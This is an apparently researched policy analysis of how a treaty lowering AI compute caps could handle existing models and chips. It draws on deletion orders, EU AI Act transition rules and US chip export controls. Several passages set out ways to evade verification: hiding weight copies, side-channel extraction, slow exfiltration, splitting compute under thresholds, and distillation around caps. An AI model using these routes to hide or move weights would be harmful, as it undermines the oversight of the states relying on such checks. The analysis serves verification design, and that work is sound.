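The FTC has since become less keen on deletion, which its settlements commonly required under the previous chair, Lina Khan. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given its users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition models. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that the settlement required no deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said that day that people viewed deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out.

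Although the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, the company certified to the agency on April 7 that it had deleted 3 million photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. Twelve years had passed since the transfer, so anyone checking the claim would first have to find out what Clarifai had made in that time.

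South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) went further on January 22, 2025, by ordering a foreign company, Alipay's Singapore company, to destroy a model that estimated whether customers had enough money to pay for purchases in Apple's App Store. The Korean payment company Kakao Pay had supplied the data of about 40 million users, without notice or consent, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) describes the order as a rare cross-border move. In June 2026, Kakao Pay lost a court challenge to its own penalties, according to Edaily, but that case didn't concern Alipay's duty to delete the model.

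The Alipay order is the closest of these to what a treaty would need, but it also shows how hard deletion is to verify. A Korean regulator can fine Alipay or make it difficult for the company to do business in Korea, but it presumably can't search a data center in Singapore or China for the model.

Two recent copyright cases reduced the legal risk for owners of finished models. In one, Bartz v. Anthropic, a US court held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) describes the $1.5 billion settlement that followed. Under the ruling, an owner can be liable for unlawful files without the model trained on them being unlawful.

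In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the Indian news agency ANI an interim order to stop OpenAI from using the agency's material to train or run ChatGPT. OpenAI had already excluded ANI's website from future training, but as Mondaq's *No Injunction Against The Machine* points out, this did not address ANI's claims over past use. Similarly, a lowered cap that governs only new training runs would not address models that have already been trained.

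### Why a rival state would want more than a sworn statement

Within one country, a company's sworn statement that it has deleted a model is decent evidence. The company usually gains little by hiding an old face recognition model, and an employee who knows the statement is false can report it to a regulator with enforcement powers. Such a statement is much weaker evidence between rival states, because the government that would have to prosecute a false statement may have asked the company to keep a copy. A frontier model could also be valuable enough, commercially or militarily, to justify a serious effort to hide it.

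Barnett argues that once other states know a model exists, even an owner that has deleted every copy may be unable to prove it. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Training spreads copies across many machines, and developers also save checkpoints of the weights along the way so that they can resume after a failure. A checkpoint from near the end of the run may be almost as good as the finished model. The owner therefore has to account for all these files, any of which someone could have copied.

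Tamper-proof logs of the training run would help verify deletion, but Barnett doesn't think they would be enough. Someone might extract the weights through a side channel, which means reconstructing them from physical traces such as a chip's power use. This would be difficult for outsiders but much easier for the developer, because it controls the building and knows how the system works.

A simple calculation shows how little a clean search proves. Suppose other states think there is a 20% chance that a government has kept a secret copy, and that a thorough inspection would find such a copy 30% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls only to

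(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

If the inspectors were looking for a large cluster of chips, and had a 90% chance of finding one that existed, the same clean result would lower the chance of a hidden cluster from 20% to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but a large cluster really is easier to find than a copy of the weights, because it needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, while a terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary portable drive.

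People may be a better source of evidence than searches, because an engineer who made a secret copy knows about it even if no scan would find it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well and note their strong precedent. But these methods work best where employees can speak safely, and a government determined to keep a copy could let only a few loyal people know about it.

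### What technical checks can show

There is a good technical answer to a narrower question, which is whether one particular device still holds a model. In a proof of secure erasure, an inspector fills the device's entire memory with random data and then asks for the data back. Nobody can compress random data, so a device that secretly keeps k bits of its old contents has no room for k bits of the new data and must guess them. The chance of guessing correctly is

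2^(−k).

A device that kept even 100 bits of a model would have about a one in 10^30 chance of passing. A model has trillions of bits, so the proof is close to conclusive for that device.

An erasure proof works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device really has, and the device can't send the old contents elsewhere or get help from another machine during the test. Neither condition is easy to guarantee in a large data center that belongs to a suspicious government. Even if both hold, the test doesn't cover a drive in another building. Erasure proofs are therefore useful for wiping known servers before their owner puts them to other work, but they can't show that a model no longer exists anywhere.

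Inspectors could instead accept that a copy may survive and check that nobody runs it. Scher and Thiergart describe attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the chip's owner declared. An enclosure around the hardware would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it.

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It could confirm that the weights in use are the ones evaluators tested earlier. When Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, Nvidia's chips already offered a form of this, but the two doubted it would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They expected most of the methods in their report to need years of research and development.

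If inspectors check which models are running, a list of approved models is much better than a list of banned ones. Software can identify a model by computing a short fingerprint of its weights file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. An owner could therefore evade a banned list by making a trivial edit to a model. The edited model would still fail a check against an approved list, because its new fingerprint wouldn't be on it. However, every harmless adaptation of an approved model would need approval too.

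Either list covers only the chips that inspectors monitor. Scher and Thiergart consider inference hard to monitor because inspectors need to know about all of it.

Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to keep the weights from ever leaving a data center and to watch that data center closely. Limiting how fast data can leave the building, as the MIRI draft would limit connections between chips, would slow down theft. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights (8 × 10^12 bits) would take about 93 days to copy out. The same connection could carry roughly 25,000 words of text per second at 40 bits a word, enough to serve a fair number of users. A thief could compress the weights to save time, and a busy service would need a faster connection, so the limit would only give inspectors more time to notice a theft.

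Tracking of the weights also has to be in place before training begins. If a model were trained under an agreement, inspectors could record where its weights went from the first day, and its later deletion would be fairly believable. Nobody kept such a record for the models that exist now. If negotiators want the option of deleting models after the cap is lowered, they should write the custody rules into the first version of the agreement.

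### What is feasible depends on who has the weights

When a single developer holds a closed model, it can easily delete the model but would find it hard to prove it had done so. Ordering deletion may still be worthwhile, because a developer that has officially deleted its model can't sell access to it and would need a lot of chips to use a hidden copy on a large scale. If each copy needs eight chips, running 1,000 copies to speed up AI research takes 8,000 chips, and according to the MIRI draft, inspectors should be able to find clusters of 10,000 fairly easily. The chip rules would therefore do much to prevent large-scale use of a hidden copy, but very little to prevent harm from a model that is dangerous when one person runs one copy, such as a model that gives real help with a biological weapon.

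Sealed storage looks better than deletion for most closed models. The owner would encrypt the weights, inspectors would wipe the known working copies, and each party would hold part of the key so that nobody could open the file alone. Like deletion, sealing can't rule out another copy, but it can be reversed if an emergency cut in the limits lapses. Evaluators could also reopen the file, with everyone's agreement, to compare the model with a suspicious one found elsewhere. However, a sealed copy could be stolen, or used if the agreement collapses, so the parties might still prefer to destroy a model if even one copy would be extremely dangerous.

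If several cloud firms host the model, inspectors have more copies and backups to account for, possibly in several countries. They also have more records to check, and could compare the developer's list of transfers with each firm's list of what it received. A state that wanted to hide a copy would need more people to keep quiet. The Rite Aid order provides a rough template for contacting everyone who has the model, although a treaty would have to include governments. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread when only a limited group has the weights, but he thinks it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody in the group had passed them on.

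A ban on use is the most practical measure here. A few large firms can switch off a public service quickly, and inspectors can try to buy access to it, much as FTC staff may pose as Everalbum's customers. But this would not show whether a firm still runs the model for its own staff, which inspectors can't check without access to the data centers.

An order to delete an open-weight model can't work once the model has been released. The developer and the main hosting sites can remove their download pages, but they can't control the copies people have already saved. Sealing the developer's copy would be pointless for the same reason. A ban on use could still keep the model out of large commercial services, which may be enough if the risk comes mainly from very wide use. But it couldn't stop private use on small, unmonitored clusters, so the only reliable time to act on such a model is before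 its release.

The last case is a successor trained on the old model's outputs. A developer asks the old model millions of questions and trains a new model to give similar answers, a method called distillation. The new model can acquire many of the old one's abilities without containing any of its weights, so those abilities remain in the new model after the old one is deleted. Comparing the two models' files would not reveal the connection.

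Training a new model on an old model's outputs could also undermine a cap on training compute. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a developer has an old model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The developer could use the old model to generate a large set of answers, then train a successor on them with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The successor would be under the cap but would benefit from a training run 100 times larger than any newcomer is allowed. Counting the old model's training compute towards the successor's total would close this loophole, but only if inspectors could tell where the training data came from.

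A treaty could borrow from the American orders, one of which required Rite Aid to delete "data, models, or algorithms" derived even partly from its customers' photos. A similar clause could cover the answers that an old model generated and any successor trained on them. Taken literally, though, it would cover far too much, because people have posted huge amounts of AI-written text online and developers who collect text from the web will pick some of it up unintentionally. A workable rule would have to apply only to deliberate distillation, or to successors that take more than a set share of their training data from the old model. Both versions depend on developers keeping honest training records. Where the records are missing, evaluators can only test what the successor can do and restrict it on that basis.

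Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models, and the deletion clause did not require it to switch them off sooner. In that time, an owner with 1,000 chips, each generating 1,000 words per second, could produce about 7.8 trillion words of training material. An order against a capable model should therefore stop its use on the first day and allow the longer period only for finding and destroying the copies.

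### Withdrawing a model from service

Developers withdraw models for commercial reasons, such as a newer model being better or cheaper to run, and use the chips for other work. They can leave the weights untouched, and have little reason to delete them, because storing a terabyte costs almost nothing compared with training a model again. Researchers may also want to compare the old model with later ones. If customers who relied on it ask for it back, the developer can load the weights onto a few chips and restart the service.

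If an agreement only told developers to "retire" models above a new cap, a developer could comply by closing public access while its staff kept using the model or used it to train a successor. If the parties want more than that, the agreement has to state whether internal use and distillation must also stop, and what happens to the stored weights. A duty to delete could also conflict with a company's promise to preserve its old models, whereas sealed storage would let the company keep the weights without being able to run them.

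## The EU AI Act's rules for models already on the market

The deletion orders in the United States and South Korea concerned models that companies had built or used unlawfully. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, covers a situation closer to a lowered limit, in which a developer releases a model lawfully and the rules later change. The Act requires developers to document their models and manage the risks, but it doesn't limit model size, so a developer can make an old model comply without withdrawing it.

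The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. A system is the finished product, such as a program that sorts job applications. The company that develops a model and puts it on the market is its provider.

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

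### Article 111 after the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. For models already on the EU market before then, Article 111 gives providers until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, changed other parts of the article but not this deadline. The table follows the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

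| What was on the market | Before | Rule for the older model or system |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Comply by August 2, 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Mark output as artificial by December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 | Comply only after a significant design change |
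| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2028 | Comply only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest |
| Components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems | August 2, 2027 | Comply by December 31, 2030 |

For general-purpose models, the cut-off depends on when someone first made the model available in the EU. If two developers finished training in the same week of July 2025, but one released its model on August 1 and the other on August 3, their deadlines are two years apart. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) softened this difference by letting providers with a model still in training tell the Commission's AI Office how and when they would comply. The Commission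 also had no power to enforce the duties until August 2, 2026.

The guidelines also say that a provider of an older model doesn't have to retrain it, or make it "unlearn" particular data, if this is impossible for things done in the past, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify the gaps in its copyright policy and data summary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found the final version clearer about what older models need. These rules are far more lenient than the American deletion orders, but the relief is conditional, so a provider that could easily fix the problem can't be sure that it applies.

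High-risk systems get a more generous exemption. If a company releases a hiring program before the high-risk rules start and never significantly changes its design, it can keep selling the program to private employers indefinitely without meeting those rules. The Omnibus postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For hiring and credit systems, the start moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, which gave companies 16 more months to release exempt systems.

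The exemption also covers new copies. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a company that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off date may go on selling others of the same type and model. This changes little for software, but if a treaty applied the same rule to chips, a manufacturer that had sold a single H100 before the cut-off could go on making H100s indefinitely.

A significant design change ends the exemption, and the provider must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including a formal assessment of the system. Some companies will probably put off improvements for that reason, even ones that would make an old system safer.

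The Act's outright bans have no exemption for older systems, including high-risk ones. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the bans have applied since February 2025 and cover practices such as social scoring, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. They restrict uses of AI rather than computation, but they are the part of the Act that most resembles a cap.

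### When a modified model counts as a new one

The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a general-purpose model before it counts as a new one. The European Commission answers this in its guidelines, which show how it intends to enforce the Act. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Whether a changed model keeps the 2027 deadline depends mainly on who changes it. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it counts any version the provider later develops from it as the same model, even if the further training happens after release. Article 111 covers older models for their whole life. A provider therefore seems able to take a model released in June 2025, train it much further, release the improved version in December 2026, and still have until the 2027 deadline to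 comply.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities or risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

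Suppose company A released a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. If A itself fine-tunes the model twice in 2026, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP each time, the total rises to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it still counts as the same model, and A has until August 2027 to comply. For comparison, the MIRI draft would limit A to 10^23 FLOP of further training.

If another company, B, does the work, the limit is a third of 3 × 10^25, or 10^25 FLOP. Each round of fine-tuning is below that limit, but together they come to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. The guidelines contain no explicit rule on adding successive modifications together. If B may count them separately, and may compare the second round with the model as it stood after the first, the limit for the second round rises to about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. Three modifications of just under a third each would then multiply the total training compute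 by (4/3)^3, or almost 2.4, without producing a new model.

B's modifications should probably be added together, because the one-third test is only an indicator of a significant change, and two rounds of training can change a model as much as one long run. If so, B becomes a provider after the second round. It must then notify the Commission, because its model inherits the original's presumption of systemic risk, but it has to document only what it changed. B also can't use A's 2027 deadline, since its model reached the market after August 2025. This is an inference from Article 111, but it is hard to see how B's new model could count as an old one.

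If A has never disclosed its training compute and B cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and B becomes a provider after the first round. Whether the same fine-tuning creates a new model can therefore depend on what B knows about the original. A treaty could avoid this by requiring developers to register the training compute of every existing model.

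### What a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would do to older models

The Commission's power to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold is the closest thing in EU law to lowering a cap. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission is to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It would do this by delegated act, a rule the Commission writes under powers the law gives it. Under the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council of member governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more.

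The next change to the threshold may well be an increase. The systemic-risk category is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the European Commission does not regard this as a fixed level of capability. A threshold meant to identify the leading models may rise as developers train larger ones, unlike a cap that holds capability steady. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold that grew at the same rate would reach 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP after two years.

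In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

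A cut to 10^24 is therefore hypothetical, but it shows how the law would treat older models. The MIRI draft lists DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, as above that level. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and gpt-oss-120B on August 5, 2025, three days after the cut-off for older models. If the Commission sent a delegated act to Parliament and the Council on November 1, 2026, and neither objected or asked for more time, the new threshold could take effect in early February 2027.

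Both models would then be above the threshold. Article 51 counts the computation that went into a model, with no exception for models already released and no transition period. The guidelines treat a model as posing systemic risk as soon as it meets the condition. These rules suggest that OpenAI would have the extra duties for gpt-oss-120B from the first day. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, and possibly sooner, because that period can start once a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold.

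DeepSeek could probably wait until August 2, 2027 to comply, because Article 111 gives providers of older models until then to meet their obligations under the Act. The article doesn't distinguish between duties they already have and duties added by a later cut. If the cut took effect after that date, DeepSeek would have no grace period either. All of this is inference, as neither the Commission nor a court has had to decide it. The Commission could presumably avoid the problem by giving the delegated act a later starting date for models already on the market.

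A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation duties, but only if the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The cut would end that exemption for models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Their providers could still write the missing documents and evaluate the risks, but they couldn't secure the copies that people had already downloaded.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced. This argument would often be strong for an old model, since its rivals improve while it stays the same. The provider has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, and the extra duties continue while the Commission considers it. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. A treaty with a falling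 cap could use the same procedure for models that exceed the new cap but are no more capable than the parties now allow.

Some providers would also have to recalculate their models' training computation. For a model below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines count only the computation that directly updates the weights. To decide whether a model has reached that level, a provider must also count the computation used to generate private training data, including discarded answers. A model at 9 × 10^23 FLOP on the first count might be above 10^24 on the second. Neither count includes the training of an older model that a developer uses for distillation, so that loophole remains.

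The Commission can fine a provider that neglects its duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model from the market, but not solely because of how much compute was used to train it.

### Is the grace period justified?

The two extra years were meant to give suppliers time to adapt their models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. That aim is reasonable for duties that depend on old records, because a developer that trained a model in 2023 had no reason to keep records in the form the Act now requires. Without a grace period, some providers would have had to choose between breaking the law and withdrawing a model that other companies had already built products on.

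This reasoning doesn't cover every duty, because a provider can report a new serious incident or protect its servers against theft without old training records. The lawmakers could have required those things immediately and allowed two years for the documentation, but they set the same deadline for everything, including the risk duties for the largest older models.

Two years is also long compared with the commercial life of many AI models. By August 2027 developers will probably have replaced much of what was on sale in mid-2025, and the replaced models will never have had to comply with the rules. The broad definition of a model makes this worse, because a provider can keep releasing improved versions of an old model under the exemption until the deadline. But models released since August 2025 have no grace period and are generally more capable, so most of the risk probably comes from models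 that the exemption doesn't cover.

Much of the recent criticism has concerned enforcement. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers with resolve. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission still faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A shortage of staff would matter for older models too, because many of them must comply by the same day in August 2027.

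### California and New York

Two American states set no separate deadline for older models. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model of that size or a substantially modified version of an existing one, so they don't have to publish one for an old model they leave unchanged. Developers' other duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, don't depend on when they trained the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now follows the Californian law closely and appears to treat earlier models in much the same way. SB 53 also counts the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP before the law existed would come under it if the developer fine-tuned it with another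 2 × 10^25.

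## US chip export controls, 2022 to 2026: new limits and chips already delivered

American export controls provide the longest record of tightening limits on AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which chips companies may supply to China. China never agreed to these controls, and they limit who may receive a chip, not how many chips exist. But the United States has tightened them several times in four years, and each time buyers already had chips that they could no longer order freely.

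The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company needs a licence from BIS to send a controlled chip to a restricted buyer, and BIS can refuse to grant one.

### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The October 2022 limit depended on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's best chips exceeded it. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower connections between chips, and could sell them without a licence. Slower connections hinder training, but a single H800 could do the calculations for AI training about as fast as an H100.

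A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the 2022 rule. The new limits no longer depended on connection speed, so they covered the A800 and H800. Chinese companies now needed a licence to order more, but they could keep using the chips they already had. DeepSeek released its V3 model fourteen months after BIS issued the new limits, and has said that it trained the model on H800s.

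Under the 2023 rule, a company based in China has also needed a licence since November 2023 for chips going to its sites in other countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20, which was slower again. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they now needed licences to export certain chips to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), which cited the companies' stock market filings. The government notified the two companies directly, so buyers had no published date to order ahead of. Chips already in China stayed there, but the suppliers had to find other customers for undelivered chips or write them off.

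In January 2026, however, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of licence applications for chips below certain limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The performance limit was higher than the performance of an H100 or H800. If the 2023 rule had made Chinese owners scrap their H800s, they would have destroyed the kind of chip that BIS was willing to consider licensing again just over two years later.

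### Why owners could keep delivered chips

These rules governed exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They didn't cover owning or running a chip, so BIS didn't have to write an exemption for chips already delivered. BIS would have struggled to restrict those chips anyway, since American officials can't remove hardware from data centers in China.

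An owner might need a licence to sell a controlled chip, even within the same country. The rules still applied if the chip was built into a foreign-made server. By 2024, BIS rules also covered items for operating, maintaining and repairing supercomputers in China, so an owner could keep such a machine but might not be able to get spare parts for it. AI chips last only a few years, by the MIRI draft's estimate, so cutting off parts and replacements gradually shrinks the existing stock.

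BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a data center in Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

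Guidance issued by BIS (2026) on May 31, 2026 came close to explicitly grandfathering existing chips. BIS told genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing their chips, an assurance that lasted less than six months.

### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect three days later, before the agency had considered public comments. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows that the data center gives, or will give, access to a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

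A "large amount" means more than 12 million TPP in total. TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's speed and adjusts it for the size of the numbers the chip works with:

TPP = 2 × M × L

where M is the peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and L is the length of each number in bits. The 2 is there because each step consists of two operations. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. By the conversion in National Law Review, 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

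The threshold of 758 H100s is about 47 times the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft treaty. At the speed the draft assumes, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, but would need more than four years for 10^26. The threshold therefore prevents Chinese companies from renting enough capacity for the largest training runs, but they can still rent enough to run many existing models. Unless BIS lowers the threshold, its effect will weaken as algorithms improve.

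The capacity can be in one data center or spread across "linked" ones that share work. A Chinese company could presumably stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would be useful for answering customers' questions but poorly suited to training one large model.

### What the rule does to chips already abroad

A data center that was already providing this much capacity to Chinese companies must obtain a licence to continue the service by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide case by case, so existing services get a grace period rather than a permanent exemption.

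It is unclear what a licence would legally permit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would give relief from. The stated penalty concerns future shipments, so an operator might be able to ignore the deadline, keep renting out its old chips and do without new American ones. That could work for a few years, until the chips wear out or customers want better ones, but it would be a bad choice for a company that is still expanding.

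Old chips can also come under the rule when their use changes. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks. In 2027 it rents all of them to a Chinese AI company, which gives that company about 15.8 million TPP. The chips haven't moved, but BIS treats the change as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale reads the rule as applying even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. The EU AI Act's exemption for old high-risk systems similarly ends when a system's design changes significantly. A data center's change of customers can be harder to detect than a design change, which leaves traces in the product.

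A separate saving clause lets shipments already in transit finish under the old rules. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), it covers shipments that were aboard a carrier under actual orders on November 19, provided they are completed by December 21. A chip still in the supplier's warehouse on November 19 does not qualify, even if the customer ordered it months earlier.

Some owners will also find it harder to resell their chips. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips' use. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions every month. A Singaporean company can therefore keep its existing chips but would have fewer potential buyers for them in Singapore.

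The rule also affects chips on order from factories. It limits how a chip manufacturer can show that a Chinese company's design is not a restricted data center chip. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, cites a Financial Times report that the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but warns that the agency now processes licences very slowly.

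### Was the existing capacity lawful?

Grace periods are normally meant for people who were acting lawfully before a rule changed. BIS disputes that this was the case for some existing data centers. The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" based in China. BIS now maintains that this phrase always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or had remote use of more than half of the data center's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation should report themselves.

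A hypothetical data center in Johor, Malaysia, has 10,000 H100s. If it rented 4,000 of them to Chinese companies from the start, the original export was probably lawful, and the operator now needs a licence to continue. If it rented them 6,000, BIS may regard the export as a violation from the day of shipment. The operator faces the same 90-day deadline in both cases, but in the second, applying for a licence means admitting to a possible offence.

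Many lawyers found this surprising. BIS had twice written that supplying computing capacity was outside its rules, and companies had built data centers on that understanding. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments significant but contestable. BIS could answer that its old opinions were about the service of providing computing power, while the 2023 rule was about shipping chips. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but it is hard on an operator who asked in 2024 whether renting was allowed and found only the old opinions.

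BIS's claim could also make the grace period less effective. An application gives BIS information it would otherwise have to find itself, including who rents the chips and how many they rent, so an operator that fears punishment for past conduct has a reason not to apply. Negotiators who want owners to declare existing chips could avoid this problem by promising that nobody will use a declaration as evidence of an earlier violation, at least if the owner declares everything on time.

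According to WilmerHale, it is also unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule without a law giving it power over remote access. BIS had supported a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that the Commerce Department considered a similar measure in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority. Companies may therefore challenge the rule in court.

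### How much computing power is at stake

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, down from its April 2026 estimate of more than a third. The estimate fell at least partly because ChinaTalk changed how it models China's supply. Among clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share is still about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk asks readers to treat these numbers as illustrative.

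Much of this capacity is new. Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026, an average of 70,000 a month, at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam. It inferred that the tenants are probably Chinese. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants, so inspectors would know where to look first. Smaller or better hidden sites are presumably missing from the data.

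ChinaTalk estimated how much the rule would delay China in reaching a given level of computing power, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops delays China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping all of it would therefore delay China by a little over ten months.

The rule will stop less than that. Some capacity will be exempt, BIS will grant some licences, and some operators will evade the rule. A simple way to combine these effects is

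R = e × d × n

where R is the share of rented capacity stopped, e is the share that isn't exempt, d is the share of the remainder for which BIS denies a licence, and n is the share of denied capacity that does not leak back through intermediaries. The table uses invented values and a round figure of one month per 10 points.

| Not exempt (e) | Licence denied (d) | No leakage (n) | Capacity stopped (R) | Delay by end of 2028 |
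|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 months |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% | 5.8 months |
| 70% | 80% | 75% | 42% | 4.2 months |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% | 1.3 months |

Three moderate weaknesses together can remove most of the effect. The delay also refers only to hardware. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability between Chinese models and others to be narrower, because developers can distil or steal other developers' models.

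The rule does not cover finished models, which is a weakness of controlling only hardware. According to Fedasiuk, the White House has stated that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. If Moonshot lost access to those servers, it would still have Kimi K3 and could run it on other chips.

### Doubts about enforcement

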